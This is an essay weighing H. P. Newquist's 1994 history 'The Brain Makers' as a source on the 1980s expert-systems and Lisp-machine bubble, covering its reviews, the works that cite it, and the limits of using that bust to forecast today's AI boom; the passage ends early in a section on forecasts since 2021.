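# H. P. Newquist's "The Brain Makers" as a source in arguments about AI winters and AI bubbles

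## The 1980s AI boom and the book that recorded it

*The Brain Makers* is a history of the artificial intelligence (AI) business by HP Newquist, an American journalist and industry analyst. Sams Publishing of Indianapolis released it in spring 1994 with the subtitle *Genius, Ego, and Greed in the Quest for Machines that Think*. It mainly covers the 1980s, when researchers and entrepreneurs founded dozens of companies to sell AI software, and special computers to run it, to large corporations and the US military. Money poured in for about five years. Then sales stalled, many of the companies shrank or went bankrupt, and the field entered an "AI winter", a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after the technology disappoints expectations.

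Writers still cite the book when they argue about whether the present AI boom is a bubble, meaning investment based on expected profits well above what the technology later earns. Some use it for facts about the 1980s and others use it to forecast. It is a much better source for the facts, though even there it matters who wrote it and what position he observed the events from.

### Newquist and his book

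From 1984 Newquist edited *AI Trends*, a newsletter on the business of AI, and he wrote columns for *Computerworld* and *AI Expert*. He chaired two industry conferences in 1987. He covered AI as an analyst of companies, not as a researcher. He says on his web page *Artificial Intelligence* that he has written a million or more words about AI, which is plausible for someone who covered the industry throughout the decade.

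According to the jacket copy on the author's page for it (Newquist Books, *The Brain Makers*), the book runs to 488 pages and starts with the mechanical men of antiquity, then covers Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of mechanical computers, and the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name. But *The Great 1980s AI Bubble* (Moravec, 1994), a mostly hostile review, places the start of "the real story" in the 1980s, and friendlier readers agreed. In April 1994, Jorn Barger summarised the whole book as a timeline on Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, in reply to John Nagle's post *"The Brain Makers", by HP Newquist* (1994). About two thirds of Barger's entries fall in 1980 or later, and most of those concern companies, their products and the people who ran them. Barger suggested that "The Great LISP-Machine Bubble" would have been a fair title.

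*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), makes the fullest use of the book's company histories. It cites the book page by page, alongside press reports and more than twenty interviews, and Phillips thanks Newquist for help. When the thesis and the book agree about a firm, they are therefore often not independent sources.

Judging by its description on Apple Books, a later edition of *The Brain Makers* continues the history past 2015. Which edition a writer uses matters if they cite the book as a view from before deep learning, but not if they cite it only for the 1980s.

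### How an expert system worked

The main product of the boom was the expert system, a program that applies hand-written if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow problem. Here is an invented one, for a car that will not start:

1. If the starter motor is silent and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, then replace it.
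3. If the battery is flat and five years old or newer, then recharge it and test the alternator.
4. If the starter motor turns and the fuel gauge reads empty, then add fuel.

Suppose a driver types in that the starter is silent, the headlights are dim and the battery is seven years old. Those facts satisfy rule 1, so the program adds to its list of facts that the battery is flat. Rule 2 now applies, and the program's advice is to replace the battery. It can also print the chain of rules behind that advice, which mattered commercially because users distrusted answers without reasons.

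If the starter is silent but the headlights are bright, no rule applies and the program gives no advice. A mechanic would suspect the starter motor or its wiring, but the program contains nothing about starters beyond those four lines. To cover this case, someone has to go back to the mechanic, write a fifth rule and check that it does not conflict with the others.

Commercial systems had hundreds of rules, and the rules could express uncertainty. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics, had a rule for patients with meningitis that might be bacterial. If the stained culture showed no organisms and the patient had serious burns, the rule gave "suggestive evidence" for one particular bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Getting such rules from specialists was a separate job called knowledge engineering. The historian Thomas Haigh describes the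 routine in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024). The engineer interviewed the expert, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rule that caused it, and took questions back to the expert.

Without its four car rules, the example is a program for matching facts against rules, which would work equally well on loan applications. The Stanford group removed the rules from MYCIN in the same way and called the result EMYCIN. Companies then sold such programs as expert-system shells, leaving customers to supply their own rules, which was the hardest part of the work. Shells appealed to sellers because they could sell the same product to a bank, an airline and a chemical plant.

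The shells also created demand for specialized hardware. Programmers wrote most of the early shells in Lisp, the main language of AI research, which let them change rules and programs quickly but ran slowly on ordinary computers and filled their memory. Richard Greenblatt, Tom Knight and others at MIT's AI laboratory had therefore built a computer for Lisp, with a first prototype in 1974, and by 1980 other laboratories were asking for copies. According to a 1983 trade article, Microship's *computers simulate human experts*, the commercial Lisp machines handled symbols faster than standard versions of Lisp could. The machines also had a mouse, which was still a novelty.

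A company that wanted to try KEE, a leading shell, needed $60,000 for the software, a workstation that might cost more than that, and staff who knew Lisp.

### The boom, 1980 to 1986

Greenblatt wanted to finance a Lisp-machine company from its own orders, while Russell Noftsker, a former administrator of the AI laboratory, wanted venture capital. They could not agree, and in 1980 their quarrel led to two companies with nearly the same product, Greenblatt's Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Noftsker's Symbolics. Fourteen of the laboratory's programmers went to Symbolics. On the software side, Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the early work on expert systems, helped found both IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. The dates and prices below come from Phillips.

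| Firm | Founded | Main product | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 1980 | Lisp machines | Bankruptcy, January 1993 |
| LMI | 1980 | Lisp machines, about $100,000 each at first | Bankruptcy, April 1987 |
| IntelliCorp | 1980, as IntelliGenetics | The shell KEE, $60,000 | Last profit of the period in 1989, then a move away from expert systems |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | The shell M.1, $12,000 | Merger with American Cimflex around the end of 1988 |
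| Gold Hill | 1984 | Lisp for the personal computer, $495 | From 85 staff to ten by March 1990, then a buyout by employees |

Governments gave the new industry its urgency. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a state-funded programme to build reasoning computers within about ten years. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book in 1983 warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, and Feigenbaum then campaigned for what he called "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Also in 1983, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, at $600 million over five years according to Barger's timeline. DARPA promised Congress direct military uses, and one of the test cases was a self-driving vehicle. The money paid for research, but government contractors also used it to buy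 shells and Lisp machines, so part of the apparent commercial market was indirect public spending.

Private money followed. IntelliGenetics raised $9 million on the stock market in December 1983, General Motors bought 11% of Teknowledge for $3 million in 1984, and Symbolics went public that November. Teknowledge went public in March 1986, with its shares selling at 81 times annualised operating earnings. Forecasts of the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, when actual revenue, by Phillips's estimate, was around $400 million. The excitement had some basis in working systems. American Express used one to help approve card purchases, and the computer maker DEC advertised large savings, since disputed, from XCON, a program that configured customers' orders.

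### The 1984 panel and the words "AI winter"

Some researchers were already uneasy. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on whether expectations were too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years the Strategic Computing Initiative had collapsed, the Fifth Generation had gone nowhere, every startup had failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said this condition was "called the 'AI Winter' by some".

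The words "by some" show that the term "AI winter" was already in use before McDermott, who is often credited with inventing it. It was modeled on "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the planet, and McDermott repeated a joke about the resemblance. He did not think an AI winter very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

Roger Schank, also of Yale, came closer to a forecast by describing a possible sequence of events. Large corporations were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, and many of the staff they hired had only read a book on the subject. Schank said these groups would produce less than their employers expected. The company presidents would then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, over the heads of the DARPA officials who understood the research. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was calmer. He told the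 audience that government funding was hard to start but, once started, would probably continue for a while.

### The bust, 1986 to 1993

Barger's timeline of the book dates the start of the AI winter to 1987, when "Bottom drops out of LISP-machine market due to saturation". Symbolics, which had 58% of a $200 million market in 1986, had already begun losing money in the second half of that year. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, reported at the time that Symbolics was laying off 160 people, 17% of its workforce, and blamed AI software firms' rush to rewrite their products in C, which ran on almost any computer. Teknowledge had switched to C at the end of 1985. Once the shells no longer needed Lisp, most customers had no reason to buy a Lisp machine.

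The customers who did want Lisp could get it more cheaply. Sun Microsystems workstations cost about half as much as a Symbolics machine and could run Lisp, though less well, and Gold Hill's version ran on a personal computer. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. LMI filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987. Symbolics lost more than $25 million on sales of $104 million in its 1987 fiscal year, and its product sales fell by about a third the following year.

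Software firms had a different problem. Expert systems kept needing new rules, as with the bright headlights in the car example. According to Haigh, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989, and few companies could afford that. Customers who bought a shell needed the seller's consultants to make it useful, so firms that had promised investors software margins became consultancies. At the low end of the market, a shell called VP Expert sold for $99. Teknowledge lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988.

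Governments withdrew money too. DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing budget towards high-speed numerical work. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, "with a whimper" in Barger's summary. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

Haigh's claim that McDermott's apocalypse took place "just as described" is a little strong. Japan stayed in computing, beginning another large programme, Real World Computing, in the same year that the Fifth Generation ended. Most of the firms that Phillips profiled still existed in some form in 1999, usually selling software for a particular task and seldom mentioning AI. The timing is also less neat than the word "winter" suggests, since Barger's timeline dates the peak of AI revenue, at $1 billion, to 1988, a year after the winter began. The Lisp-machine business did collapse quickly, as did investors'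 belief that AI was an industry of its own.

### Newquist's explanation

The nearest thing to a thesis is the subtitle, which names three human traits, "genius, ego, and greed". The jacket copy at Newquist Books says outright that "in the story of man and machines, man is the real story". The later edition's description at Apple Books adds that the industry fell because it had promised more than researchers could deliver. Both descriptions are publicity, but they fit what Newquist was telling people in the 1980s. *Artificial Intelligence*, a late-1980s article for Macintosh programmers in Call-A.P.P.L.E., quotes him as saying that everyone with a doctorate in Lisp programming from MIT, Carnegie Mellon or Stanford had formed a company.

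Phillips illustrates the argument with episodes from the book in which the people in charge oversold, overspent or did not know their customers. Teknowledge hired salesmen straight from business school. They had no time to prepare a proper demonstration, so they showed corporate buyers a program that chose wine to go with dinner. At Symbolics, a new chief began promoting the next model before it was ready, and customers stopped ordering the current one. Noftsker returned to the job and, on this account, booked sales by shipping machines that did not yet work and having them repaired later. Palladian, which sold financial advice software, spent more than $20 million of venture capital with little to show for it.

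Phillips, who relied on the book more than anyone, found that it "does not analyze too deeply" why things went as they did. Phillips's thesis lists the causes: academic founders with no management experience, confusion between selling products and selling consulting, customers who could not use what they had bought, and hype that nobody in the industry wanted to slow down. Newquist's stories support all of these. They help less in deciding how much the personalities mattered, because cheap general-purpose computers would have undercut the Lisp machine whoever was running Symbolics. Knight, who helped design the machine and then joined Symbolics, told Phillips that the company's management was never better than mediocre, but he thought it would probably have struggled even with good management.

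## How well the book's account holds up

Newquist was close to the people he wrote about, so he could report who had quarrelled with whom and which firm was running out of money. Explaining why a whole industry failed is harder from that position, and other evidence helps most with that question.

### Moravec's review

Hans Moravec reviewed the book in *AI Magazine*, which the AI researchers' association publishes. He found the descriptions of people and events good, "if glib", and the book "pretty interesting" within its one-sided scope, but he described the technical explanations as "ranging from poor to inane". He did not dispute any dates, sums of money or company histories, which counts in the book's favour because he knew the field and plainly disliked Newquist's tone.

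His main complaint was that Newquist sneers at academics whenever he can and fawns over executives from the best business schools. If he is right, this affects the book's explanation of the bust. Most of the early founders were academics, and an author who thinks academics are hopeless at business will tend to blame them for ruining the industry.

Moravec also listed gaps in the book. Newquist saw Stanford mainly through Feigenbaum's companies, so John McCarthy's AI laboratory there barely appears. He dismissed Allen Newell's research on reasoning programs at Carnegie Mellon, which nobody had tried to sell. He overlooked Mathematica, Stephen Wolfram's successful program for technical users. Moravec was not neutral about the first two gaps, since he was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon and had done his doctorate in McCarthy's laboratory.

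His robotics example is still important. He credited McCarthy's laboratory with setting off a robotics boom about five years before the AI boom. The pioneering companies, which made small assembly robots and vision systems, failed just as robots were becoming essential to factories. He thought something similar had happened with expert systems, and that by 1994 hundreds of ordinary companies were using AI techniques in house. A history of AI vendors would mostly miss this in-house use.

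Time's article *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from about 1987, gives him some support. Du Pont's head of AI told the magazine that the company had 200 expert systems in use and expected 2,000 by 1990. Phillips, however, concluded that companies deployed very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s. The two claims are probably about different kinds of system. Phillips was discussing large systems written in Lisp, which customers struggled to connect to their databases, while Du Pont's head of AI attributed the spread of its systems to cheap software on personal computers. The Du Pont figures also come from the man who ran the programme.

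### Were the founders to blame?

Moravec did not reject the book's explanation, but he said that "naivete and dilettantism" deserved equal billing with the genius, ego and greed in its subtitle. His account of how the bubble burst, however, relies on the cheap computers and the rewriting of programs in C that undercut the Lisp machine, and on clients who found they could build their own expert systems for less. The cheap computers explain less of what happened to the software firms, which could move to the new machines and often did.

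Many of the people who ran those software firms agreed with Newquist. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, with a session on why the business declined. Feigenbaum said that AI was so marginal in the early 1980s that its companies could attract only second-tier and third-tier managers. IntelliCorp went through five chief executives. Of one he had chosen in a hurry at Teknowledge, Feigenbaum said, "He just wrecked the company." Brad Allen of Inference, which sold a shell called ART, said that early success had led to hubris. These are firsthand accounts, but founders may well prefer blaming a hired manager to blaming the product.

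Two remarks at the same meeting count against the theory. Allen pointed out that people with the same academic background had done extremely well in networking and databases. Paul Harmon, who like Newquist had edited a newsletter on the industry, said that the people selling expert-system tools for personal computers and mainframes were not academics, yet the whole market faded at about the same time.

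Harmon overstated his half of the argument. According to Phillips, a former Dartmouth computer scientist founded AICorp, one of the main mainframe firms. AICorp also raised $21.4 million on the stock market in June 1990, when the Lisp firms had been in trouble for years. Still, if bad management were the main cause, I would not expect the comparison to come out as it did.

Another IntelliCorp founder, Peter Friedland, argued that there was little to explain, because few companies backed by venture capital last ten years under the same name. He said that one of the four leading early biotechnology firms had survived. The moderator, Burton Grad, answered that database companies had disappeared too, but their market had become enormous and IntelliCorp's had not.

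Haigh makes the same comparison in his 2024 history. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also began as a disputed idea, went through prototypes in university and industrial laboratories, and reached the market through startups with academic connections, including Oracle. Haigh explains the difference by arguing that a company could not use an expert-system shell without acquiring new skills. The product was supposed to replace scarce experts, but the company had to hire a new kind of expert to maintain it, at a time when a shortage had driven up their wages.

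Haigh does not cite Newquist, so where the two agree, Haigh gives the book some independent support. He is less independent of the founders, because he attended the 2018 meeting. He said there that he had known nothing about the industry beforehand and had expected firms that burned venture capital without ever doing proper business. He was surprised to hear that most had real customers and had reached revenues of $10 million to $30 million. This is useful evidence against reading the 1980s as pure hype.

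### What the customers could not do

Others at the meeting said the problem was the knowledge itself. Feigenbaum recalled that in 1987 he asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories what message to take home about expert systems, and was told, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Doug Lenat, who had advised Inference, said that customers first turned off most of ART's advanced features because they did not understand them, and what remained was too weak to pay for itself. At another session of the Computer History Museum meeting, Lenat added that expert systems lacked common sense, the things everyone knows and nobody writes down. He had a stake in that diagnosis, having spent decades and about $200 million building a program to supply common sense.

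*AI memories*, a blog post by a former analyst who helped Teknowledge raise money, gives further technical reasons. Collections of rules were hard to debug and maintain. The programs could not learn from large amounts of data. The method also assumed that the rules already existed in an expert's head and only had to be written down.

The same post independently describes the Teknowledge wine adviser, which Phillips tells as a story about inexperienced salesmen. The analyst remembered the adviser as having about 40 rules. When he suggested building a more serious demonstration, the company told him it did not have the resources. In hindsight he thought this should have warned him how difficult the technology was to use. So the anecdote holds up, but it also supports a technical explanation. If the firm that made the shell could not spare the effort to build a convincing example, its customers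 were unlikely to manage it.

### How much did XCON save?

XCON, which configured orders for DEC's computers, was the industry's favourite proof that expert systems paid. Published figures for its savings differ widely:

- $40 million over six years, a total that circulates online
- $25 million a year, according to Time
- more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system, which Haigh reports as DEC's boast

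The last of these leads back to DEC. Haigh cites Barker and O'Connor (1989), *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital*, an article by members of DEC's team, for the number of staff maintaining the company's expert systems, and the savings figure probably comes from there too. The source of the six-year total is less clear. Haigh gives general references to Newquist and to Daniel Crevier's history of the period, but doesn't show which of them gave the number, if either did. It may be a garbled version of the annual figure. XCON went into service around 1981, so a statement that it was saving $40 million a year after six years could easily have lost the words "a year".

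All three figures could be true. For example, savings of $1, $2, $4, $7, $11 and $15 million in successive years would total $40 million over six years, and annual savings could then have risen to $25 million and later to $40 million. But I know of no yearly figures that support this.

The difference matters for explaining the bust. Suppose each of DEC's 59 maintenance staff cost $100,000 a year, a round number chosen for illustration, or $5.9 million in total. Savings of $40 million a year would far exceed that. But if the $40 million was spread over six years, or about $6.7 million a year, maintenance would have used up nearly all of it, and the industry's best example would hardly have been worth copying.

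The annual figure is better sourced, but DEC had good reason to publicise a large number. In 1984 it had paid $2 million for a tenth of Carnegie Group, an expert-systems company that XCON's designer, John McDermott, had helped to found. It also sold workstations for AI software.

There is less doubt that XCON was hard to maintain. A reader of *AI memories* who had helped move the program from Carnegie Mellon to DEC said that at each update, McDermott would interview an expert and add some new rules, and the program would start looping. It would work again after hours of debugging, until the next update. The developers tried to control this by adding a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order. That largely defeated the purpose of an expert system, whose selling point was that it chose the next rule itself. Ordinary Lisp code handled some of the hardest parts. The reader still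 called XCON "quite useful".

### The government as a customer

Public money paid for many of the industry's early sales. Phillips found that firms with close ties to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon won the big early contracts and then struggled to sell to anyone else. Inference, her contrasting case, had no strong ties to those universities, found DARPA work hard to get and had to look for private customers. One was American Express, whose system for approving purchases reached a first prototype of 520 rules in six months and earned an estimated annual return of 45% to 67%.

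The contrast is weaker than it looks. Inference's first customer was NASA, and the company also worked for DARPA and the Air Force. At the Computer History Museum meeting, Allen, who had been at Inference, said that federal money gave the early companies an extremely skewed picture of their market. His firm was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its product. The buyers were early adopters trying out the technology, and many then decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. An executive who expanded because of those sales may have looked greedy afterwards, but he was responding to real orders.

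Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, tell the story from DARPA's side. The agency commissioned their history, and the official in charge wanted them to work mainly from interviews with himself and his colleagues, but they insisted on using documents as well. They never got complete access to the agency's files, and found more and better papers in the garages, attics and basements of former staff. DARPA withdrew its support before they had finished. Their history is therefore more independent than most commissioned histories, but has some gaps in its record.

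Their list of officials shows how unstable the leadership was at DARPA, the industry's most important patron. The agency had seven directors, one of them acting, in the ten years of the Strategic Computing programme. Its computing office got a new head in November 1987, just before the agency dropped its autonomous vehicle. In a passage that Haigh quotes, Roland and Shiman conclude that the leadership "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet." Haigh adds that federal budget cuts played a part. Even a perfectly managed AI company would have lost that business, because these causes were outside its control.

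### Counting people and words instead of companies

Companies are only one measure of how a field is doing. Haigh (2023), in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, disputes the earlier AI winter that many histories date from about 1974 to 1980, after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain to cut its AI funding. Haigh reports that the AI group within the ACM, the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

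These numbers are good evidence that interest in AI was spreading, but they don't measure funding, since people could join without having a grant or even working in AI. Haigh accepts that tighter rules at DARPA probably hurt the few elite laboratories that had been used to easy funding. Phillips, citing Newquist, says that researchers turned to industry as DARPA's support declined. Both accounts can be right, because the founders of the best-known companies came largely from those laboratories. A history that follows these founders will make the 1970s look harder than they were for everyone else in the field.

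For the later period, Haigh used Google's count of how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English texts. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" peaked in the 1980s and then fell for two decades. By 2010 they were less than a third as frequent as at the peak, and still falling. The phrase "expert systems", which was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, fell faster. Newquist could not have known in 1994 how long the slump would last.

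But the count measures the popularity of a name. Researchers who worked on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, carried on under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", so the count leaves out their work. It also leaves out work in other languages, and in South Korea AI funding and publications rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The count is also a poor guide to funding, since it stalled in the mid-1960s, which historians usually describe as a golden age for AI.

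Neither measure reveals much about the commercial bust itself. At the Computer History Museum meeting, Harmon suggested a better one, counting the attendees and advertising vendors at the main AI conference each year. He remembered both numbers falling but gave no figures.

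## Who cites the book, and for what

Most writers who cite *The Brain Makers* use it as a source on what happened to a particular company or project in the 1980s. They seldom use it to argue about the present, though some of the citations are in articles about AI winters, which people read for their lessons.

### The encyclopedia article on AI winters

Many people today probably come across the book through Wikipedia's article on AI winters. Its editors cite Newquist for six statements, often alongside Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI research and once alongside a 2005 *New York Times* article by John Markoff.

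| Statement in the article | Pages in Newquist | Cited with |
|---|---|---|
| An expert-systems industry grew up, and by 1985 companies were spending over a billion dollars on AI | 189–201 | Crevier |
| Expert systems proved useful only in a few special contexts | 296 | Crevier |
| Some customers took over the support of their own Lisp systems | none given | nobody |
| The Fifth Generation project ended "with a whimper" | none given | nobody |
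| Expectations of that project had run well ahead of what was possible | 431–434 | Crevier |
| New names for AI work helped researchers get funding | 423 | Markoff |

All six are about the past. The editors support the article's passage on the 2020s boom with news stories and a UNESCO report instead. Even for the past, they rely much more on Crevier, citing him in thirteen footnotes and Newquist in five, and they do not use Newquist for the 1960s and 1970s.

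Two of the statements depend on Newquist alone. One is his line that the Fifth Generation project "ended not with a successful roar, but with a whimper", the source of the phrase in Barger's timeline. Only the date in that sentence, 1 June 1992, can be checked. The other is the remark about Lisp customers, which is cited without a page number, so a reader would have to search the whole book to confirm it.

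The footnote to page 423 has a worse problem. It is attached to the claim that researchers in the mid-2000s called their work "informatics" or "machine learning" partly because the new names made it easier to get money, and a book from 1994 cannot be evidence for that. The book could show that researchers were already renaming their work by 1994, which is likely enough, since McDermott had imagined this at the 1984 panel. Markoff's article doesn't support the claim very well either, because the line the editors quote from it describes what people did when AI was "at its low point".

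### The billion dollars of 1985

The billion dollars is the number in that table most likely to interest someone writing about bubbles. The editors add that most of the money went to companies' in-house AI departments. Their notes to Newquist and Crevier come at the end of a paragraph that also covers XCON's savings and the rise of the software and hardware firms, so a reader can't tell which book the billion came from, or whether both have it. If both do, they may have used the same trade estimate, in which case they would not be independent evidence for the figure.

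Later writers have added little. In the 2003 edition of their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote that the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to "billions of dollars in 1988", a vaguer amount for a different year.

Phillips looked more closely and found that reputable magazines gave very different numbers for the same year. The thesis therefore charts approximate AI revenues from 1983 to 1990 by averaging Newquist's figures with those from two magazine articles. But the articles appeared in January and July 1985, so they could only forecast revenues for later years. Only Newquist could have supplied actual revenues for the second half of the decade, which makes the chart a weak check on his figures.

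It is also unclear what the billion includes. Phillips puts sales of expert systems in 1985 at $74 million, and the Lisp-machine market was worth about $200 million in 1986, for a total of less than $300 million. The rest could be what companies spent on their own staff, ordinary computers and consultants, which would fit the statement that most of the money stayed in house. But in-house spending is the hardest part to count, because no seller records it as revenue and the total depends on what each company chose to call AI.

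Barger's timeline of the book has AI *revenue* reaching a billion dollars in 1988, three years after the 1985 figure. The two billion-dollar figures therefore probably measure different things, and a writer who compares the 1985 figure with a present-day AI company's sales is comparing spending with income.

Other totals from the period are just as imprecise. The encyclopedia, citing Crevier, describes the Lisp-machine business that collapsed in 1987 as an industry worth half a billion dollars, more than twice the $200 million of the year before. Crevier may have been counting something wider, such as Lisp software. I would use these totals only as a rough indication of scale.

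### Two works that depend on the book

Roland and Shiman cite Newquist in eleven notes across two chapters of their history of the Strategic Computing programme. Nine are in the chapter on AI, which follows IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, two companies that DARPA paid to develop better expert-system tools. They acknowledge in one note that they "largely based" this account on Newquist. For the chapter's general history of AI research, they relied mainly on Crevier, Russell and Norvig's textbook, and a book by the science writer Mitchell Waldrop. The encyclopedia's editors similarly use Crevier for the laboratories and Newquist mostly for the industry.

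But Roland and Shiman disagree with Newquist about IntelliCorp, which at first sold the use of its software online. Newquist described this business as entirely a service. They reply, in the same note, that a program a company develops once and sells repeatedly is partly a product, and that the firm's real trouble was a lack of demand. The correction is small, but it affects the explanation of the bust, because Phillips lists confusion between products and consulting as one of the main causes.

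Roland and Shiman also interviewed people who had worked at both companies, and Frederick Hayes-Roth of Teknowledge commented on a draft of the chapter. Those interviews are the independent evidence. A story about IntelliCorp that appears in Newquist, in Phillips and in Roland and Shiman may still have only one source if no interview or document supports it.

Phillips used the book "for its data" and interviewed Newquist by telephone in January 1999. Besides the company anecdotes, the thesis takes its short history of the university laboratories, the researchers' move into industry and the Japanese programme largely from pages 45 to 153.

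Unlike the other two, Phillips drew a warning from all this for the technology start-ups of the late 1990s, which Phillips thought were still making many of the same mistakes. The thesis advises founders to learn what their customers can actually do, and to sell a finished product for one line of business instead of a set of tools. That advice is sensible whether or not AI fails again.

The thesis ends with the broader judgement that AI had real promise but was "not an industry in and of itself". That was a fair reading of the 1980s in 1999, but it no longer holds. By August 2025, forecasters expected large technology companies to spend $364 billion on AI that year. Phillips's conclusion could be wrong as a forecast even if all the facts taken from Newquist were right.

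The comparison to a bubble goes back at least to Moravec's 1994 review of the book, which called the episode "one of the 1980s' smaller speculative bubbles". People who quote the review today might keep the word "smaller", because it limits the comparison.

### Histories that leave it out

Some writers on the same subject do not use Newquist. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, asks how American AI researchers persuaded the government to pay for their work. According to Garvey, they promised thinking machines in the 1950s and 1960s and lost credibility when the machines failed to appear. In the 1980s, Feigenbaum used the threat of Japan instead. He gave an invited speech in Tokyo in 1981 praising the Fifth Generation project and calling for more international collaboration, then went home and toured computer science departments at his own expense, warning of the danger the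 project posed.

The essay has 43 notes and a list of suggested reading, and Newquist is in neither. Garvey quotes Crevier for the 1970s, an oral history for Feigenbaum's campaign, and Roland and Shiman for the Strategic Computing programme. Newquist is missing partly because the essay is about public money and contains little about companies. But Garvey also complains that AI insiders and developers have written most of the field's history, and a business journalist's book would have been some help with that. The essay also compares the Japanese scare with the current rivalry between the United States and China, and suggests that the Chinese threat may have more substance. If *The Brain Makers* were a standard source for warnings about the present, I would expect an essay like this to cite it.

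Haigh's 2024 column on the bust, in Communications of the ACM, does not list the book either. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) also does not list it, though it compares the expert-systems boom directly with the one in large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Roland and Shiman list a Ted E. Senator as co-author of a 1986 article on DARPA's naval AI projects, so he probably remembers the boom himself and may not have needed a journalist's account.

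Haigh and Garvey could still have drawn on Newquist indirectly, since both use Roland and Shiman, who relied on him for company histories. But neither borrows from those histories. Haigh quotes a passage about DARPA's leadership, and Garvey uses Roland and Shiman for the Strategic Computing programme and for a remark at one of its conferences.

Three works that leave the book out are too few to show that writers on LLMs ignore it, and leaving it out is not a criticism. But given these omissions, anyone who calls the book influential in the current debate should be able to name a writer it influenced, not just an encyclopedia footnote that cites it.

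### Is the timeline "frequently cited"?

According to the same encyclopedia's biography of Newquist, the AI timeline he developed for the book "is frequently cited as a map of the rise and fall" of the industry. The only reference for this claim is a *Boston Globe* review from 15 June 1994, about two months after the book came out, so it cannot show how often people cited the book over the following thirty years.

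The claim that the timeline is frequently cited currently has no support. If it were true, the works that rely on the book most should mention the timeline. The encyclopedia's own article on AI winters does not mention a timeline, and neither do Roland and Shiman in their eleven notes. Barger's timeline is one reader's digest of the whole book. The claim may be true of newsletters or conference talks that are now hard to find.

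HP Newquist says on his own web page that the *New York Times*, NPR, the *Wall Street Journal* and other outlets have cited his work. This is easy to believe, since reporters often call industry analysts for comment, but he doesn't say that they cited the book. He also writes there that the book "is considered the definitive history" of attempts to build thinking machines, without saying who considers it so.

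### Similar titles and wrong dates

*Brainmakers*, by David H. Freedman, a writer for the magazine *Discover*, came out at the same time as Newquist's book. A few hours after Nagle announced Newquist's book on Usenet, Moravec replied with a warning not to confuse the two. Freedman's book is about research. According to Moravec, Freedman attacks "top-down" AI, in which programmers write the reasoning into the machine, and praises "bottom-up" work, which tries to produce intelligent behaviour from simpler parts. A writer who mixes up the books could easily credit Newquist with a scientific argument against expert systems, when he wrote about the business of selling them.

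The encyclopedia's reference also mixes two editions. It gives the 1994 date and the original publisher, but the ISBN, 978-0-9885937-1-8, belongs to a later reissue. The encyclopedia's page references stop at 434, which would fit the first edition's 488 pages. A reader who orders the book by ISBN may find different text on those pages. The safest citation gives the publisher and year of the copy used. One of the encyclopedia's two entries for the book also gets the subtitle wrong, with "Search" in place of "Quest".

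Roland and Shiman misdate the book to 1984 in their first note citing it. This is a slip, since Newquist describes events of 1992, but it could lead a reader to think he predicted the collapse of Symbolics. He wrote the book as a history, after most of the damage was done.

### Newquist and the current boom

Newquist still produces work about AI. He curated a touring museum exhibition, *Artificial Intelligence: Your Mind & The Machine*, and in 2023 he released the overture to a "Symphony for Artificial Intelligence". He watched the last commercial boom from close up, so he would be an obvious person to ask whether the current one will end the same way.

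On his web page about AI, H. P. Newquist does not say whether he thinks LLMs are a bubble. He defines the field, lists his credentials and promotes the book with a line from the *Washington Times* about its "lessons for the entire industry". That line was a reviewer's opinion of a book about the 1980s. Reporting that Newquist thinks LLMs are a bubble would require a dated quotation from him, not an inference from what he wrote about Symbolics.

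## Does the expert-systems bust predict the fate of today's AI boom?

The argument that the 1980s are happening again has four steps:

1. Companies and researchers make inflated claims for AI.
2. The technology needs costly special hardware.
3. Customers run pilot projects, and the results disappoint them.
4. Funding collapses.

Expert systems went through all four steps. The fourth is the one being predicted for today's AI boom, so the argument works only if the first three tend to cause it, and a single earlier bust is weak evidence that they do.

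Phillips's warning to start-ups drew on Newquist. Senator and Haigh do not cite him, and Jerry Kaplan, who expects another bust, remembers the first one because he co-founded Teknowledge. If the forecasts by Senator, Haigh and Kaplan turn out wrong, that will not be evidence against *The Brain Makers*.

### Forecasts since 2021

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described a field that swings between "AI springs" and "AI winters". She gave self-driving cars and conversational companions as examples of products that had proved much harder to build than people expected.

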